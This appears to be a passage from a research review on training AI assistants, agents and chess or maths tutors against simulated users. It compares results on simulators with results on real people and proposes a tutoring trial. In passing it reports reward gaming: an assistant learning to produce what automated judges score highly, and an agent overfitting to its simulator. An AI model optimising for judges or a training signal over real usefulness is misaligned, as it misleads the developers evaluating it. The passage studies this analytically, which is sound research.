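The assistant trained against the role-player gained 20 points with its training partner but 12 with the second fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator gained 20 points with its training partner and 22 with the second simulator. In a related comparison that used the role-player with a real first message, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage grew as conversations went on, as expected if early mistakes lead the assistant into situations it did not encounter in training.

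Suh and colleagues suggest that developers could use such swaps as a practical substitute for tests on people. The swaps correctly identified the best of the three assistants that people judged. But in the swaps, training against the role-player appeared to add 12 points, while people saw no benefit from it. The writing tasks differed from those in the simulation, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Another likely reason is that the assistant also learned to produce what the judges score highly, and the swaps change the simulated user but not the judges.

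The benefits of fine-tuning the simulator also varied by subject. On WildBench, the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained against the role-player, and 10.2 points more in editing. There was no significant difference in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mostly on the assistant's ability to solve problems. A maths tutor differs because its job is to get someone else to solve the problem.

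Fine-tuning on real messages also does not produce a good simulator for every purpose. UserLM-8B, an earlier model with similar training on WildChat, was one of the four specialised models in the customer-service study, where it scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 23 other simulators in conversations about writing, and it came closest to real users. The real conversations in that comparison overlap with UserLM-8B's training data, which gives it an advantage. Still, imitating how people chat about an essay is a different skill from acting out a long list of instructions.

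### Agents tested only on other simulators

Two further experiments show how training results change with the simulator, although neither tested its trained agents on people. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents against a user simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2. They set the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.1 in one version and 1.0 in the other. The lower setting makes replies much more predictable.

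The agent trained with the predictable user learned faster and earned higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues also tested both agents during training with GPT-4.1 as the user. On shop tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, but its score did not decline when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the user. With GPT-4.1, the agent trained with the more varied user stayed stable or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the first agent.

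A developer who watched only the training reward would have chosen the worse agent and trained it too long. The experiment clearly shows an agent overfitting to its simulator, but it is only weak evidence about how people in a real population vary. Raising the temperature makes the same simulated user's wording less predictable but doesn't add users who differ in ability or patience. Combining different models might do more, since Mehri and colleagues found that some pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour, when combined, resembled real users more closely than either did alone.

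Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to simulate users who are difficult in realistic ways. They trained it first on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they wrote each message, and then to produce 13 behaviours such as withholding a preference or gradually changing the request. Using the same reinforcement learning method, they trained one agent against this simulator and another against GPT-5.5. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine other simulators as users.

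The agent trained against MIMESIS did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. The average rose to 31.1 when another model also turned the simulator's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes. The simulator invents those thoughts, so the extra gain shows that detailed feedback helps the agent learn, but it doesn't show that the feedback resembles what a person would think.

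The agent was tested with nine partners, so it is unlikely to have just learned the quirks of one simulator. The results are weaker evidence of how it would do with people, because language models playing users behave alike in many ways. Suh and colleagues found that a 12-point gain on an unfamiliar simulator disappeared with real users. The average difference here is much smaller, though it is measured on a different scale.

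Phan and colleagues make one comparison between simulated and real users. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on τ-bench in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4 to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the customer. With simulators trained for the purpose, the rate was within about 10 points of the rate with people. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from their study, the comparison mixes two agents, and some of the commercial models' apparent error is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

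### A chess tutor trained on simulated players

Yang and colleagues used simulated chess players to train tutors. They trained the tutors on positions in which a real player had made a poor move. The tutor wrote guidance, a simulated player read it and chose a new move, and a chess engine measured how much better the new move was. The tutor's reward was based on that improvement.

Three tutors started from the same fine-tuned model. The first had no reinforcement learning, the second had reinforcement learning with a player simulated by GPT-5.4, and the third had it with a version of StudentSim trained on many players' pooled records. Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' guidance without knowing which tutor had written it, producing 74 annotations.

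| Tutor | Free of misleading factual errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 was less accurate than the one with no reinforcement learning. This fits the worry that an unrealistic student can make a tutor worse, but the percentages correspond to 53 and 56 error-free annotations out of 74, and a difference of three could easily be chance. StudentSim's tutor had 67, a much clearer improvement.

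The improvement may have little to do with how faithfully StudentSim imitates players, because the reward used to train the tutor with StudentSim had two components that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One lowered the reward when the guidance misdescribed the board, for instance by placing a piece on the wrong square, and the other raised it when the guidance followed the intended teaching style. The raters checked for much the same things, looking for factual errors and judging personalisation for a student who prefers to learn through questions. StudentSim led GPT-5.4 by only 0.23 points on a five-point scale for overall quality of guidance, which neither component targets as directly.

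Yang and colleagues argue that the extra components are themselves a benefit of StudentSim, because they use its internal workings, which developers can't access in GPT-5.4. This is a fair argument for using an open model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated player's fidelity. Both components score the tutor's explanation rather than the simulated player's reply, so the researchers could have added them to the reward based on GPT-5.4's moves. They could also have trained a tutor with StudentSim's moves alone. Either experiment would have separated the effect of a better simulated player from that of a better-designed reward.

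The raters judged the tutors' explanations, but the experiment did not test whether students learned chess from them. An expert can recognise a false statement about the board, but will find it harder to tell from reading a series of questions whether they would help a weaker player next time. Yang and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and do not claim to have built the best tutor.

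*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning to train a tutor, with a language model playing the student. Yang and colleagues group it with work whose simulated students were not trained on real learners' records. If the finding about role-players in writing also holds in teaching, a tutor's rising score with such a student is weak evidence that it has become better for real students.

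Direct measurements of learning can contradict promising simulation results, as the earlier experiment with a fractions tutor showed. That experiment gives reason for caution about relying on simulation in general, but it did not test language-model students because its simulated students were statistical models.

### Testing psychometric fit by itself

None of these trials varied only how well a simulator fits a psychometric model of real people and then tested the trained policy on people. Suh and colleagues came closest, because they changed only the simulator and then tested with real users. But they did not measure whether their simulated users had realistic abilities or learned at a realistic pace, and such measures hardly apply to someone asking for help with a blog post. Yang and colleagues measured fidelity to individual students, but their tutors' rewards also differed in other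 ways.

A tutoring experiment could combine the strengths of both. The researchers would fit one simulator to real students' records and then make several versions of it, each with a single fault:

| Simulated class | What the researchers change |
|---|---|
| Matched | Nothing |
| Too able | Average ability one standard deviation too high |
| Too alike | Correct average, but a quarter of the human spread |
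| Wrong mistakes | Correct scores, but wrong answers drawn at random |
| Too quick | Correct starting level, but twice the human learning rate |

Researchers would train tutors on each class of simulated students with the same reward and method, repeating the training several times because reinforcement learning results can vary by chance. Real students would then work with a randomly assigned tutor and take tests before the lessons, immediately after them and some weeks later.

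The earlier worked examples suggest that the matched class would produce a better tutor than the class that is too able or the one that is too quick, but the robotics experiments give some reason to think it might not.

Such a trial would be large. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two tutors four times out of five takes about 390 students per tutor. A trial the size of the fractions experiment, with 220 students in two equal groups, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more. If scores on the first test correlate at 0.7 with those on the final test, using them to account for what students already knew would reduce the 390 to about 200 students per tutor, or 1,000 for all five classes. Assigning whole school classes to a tutor instead of individual students would increase the number needed.
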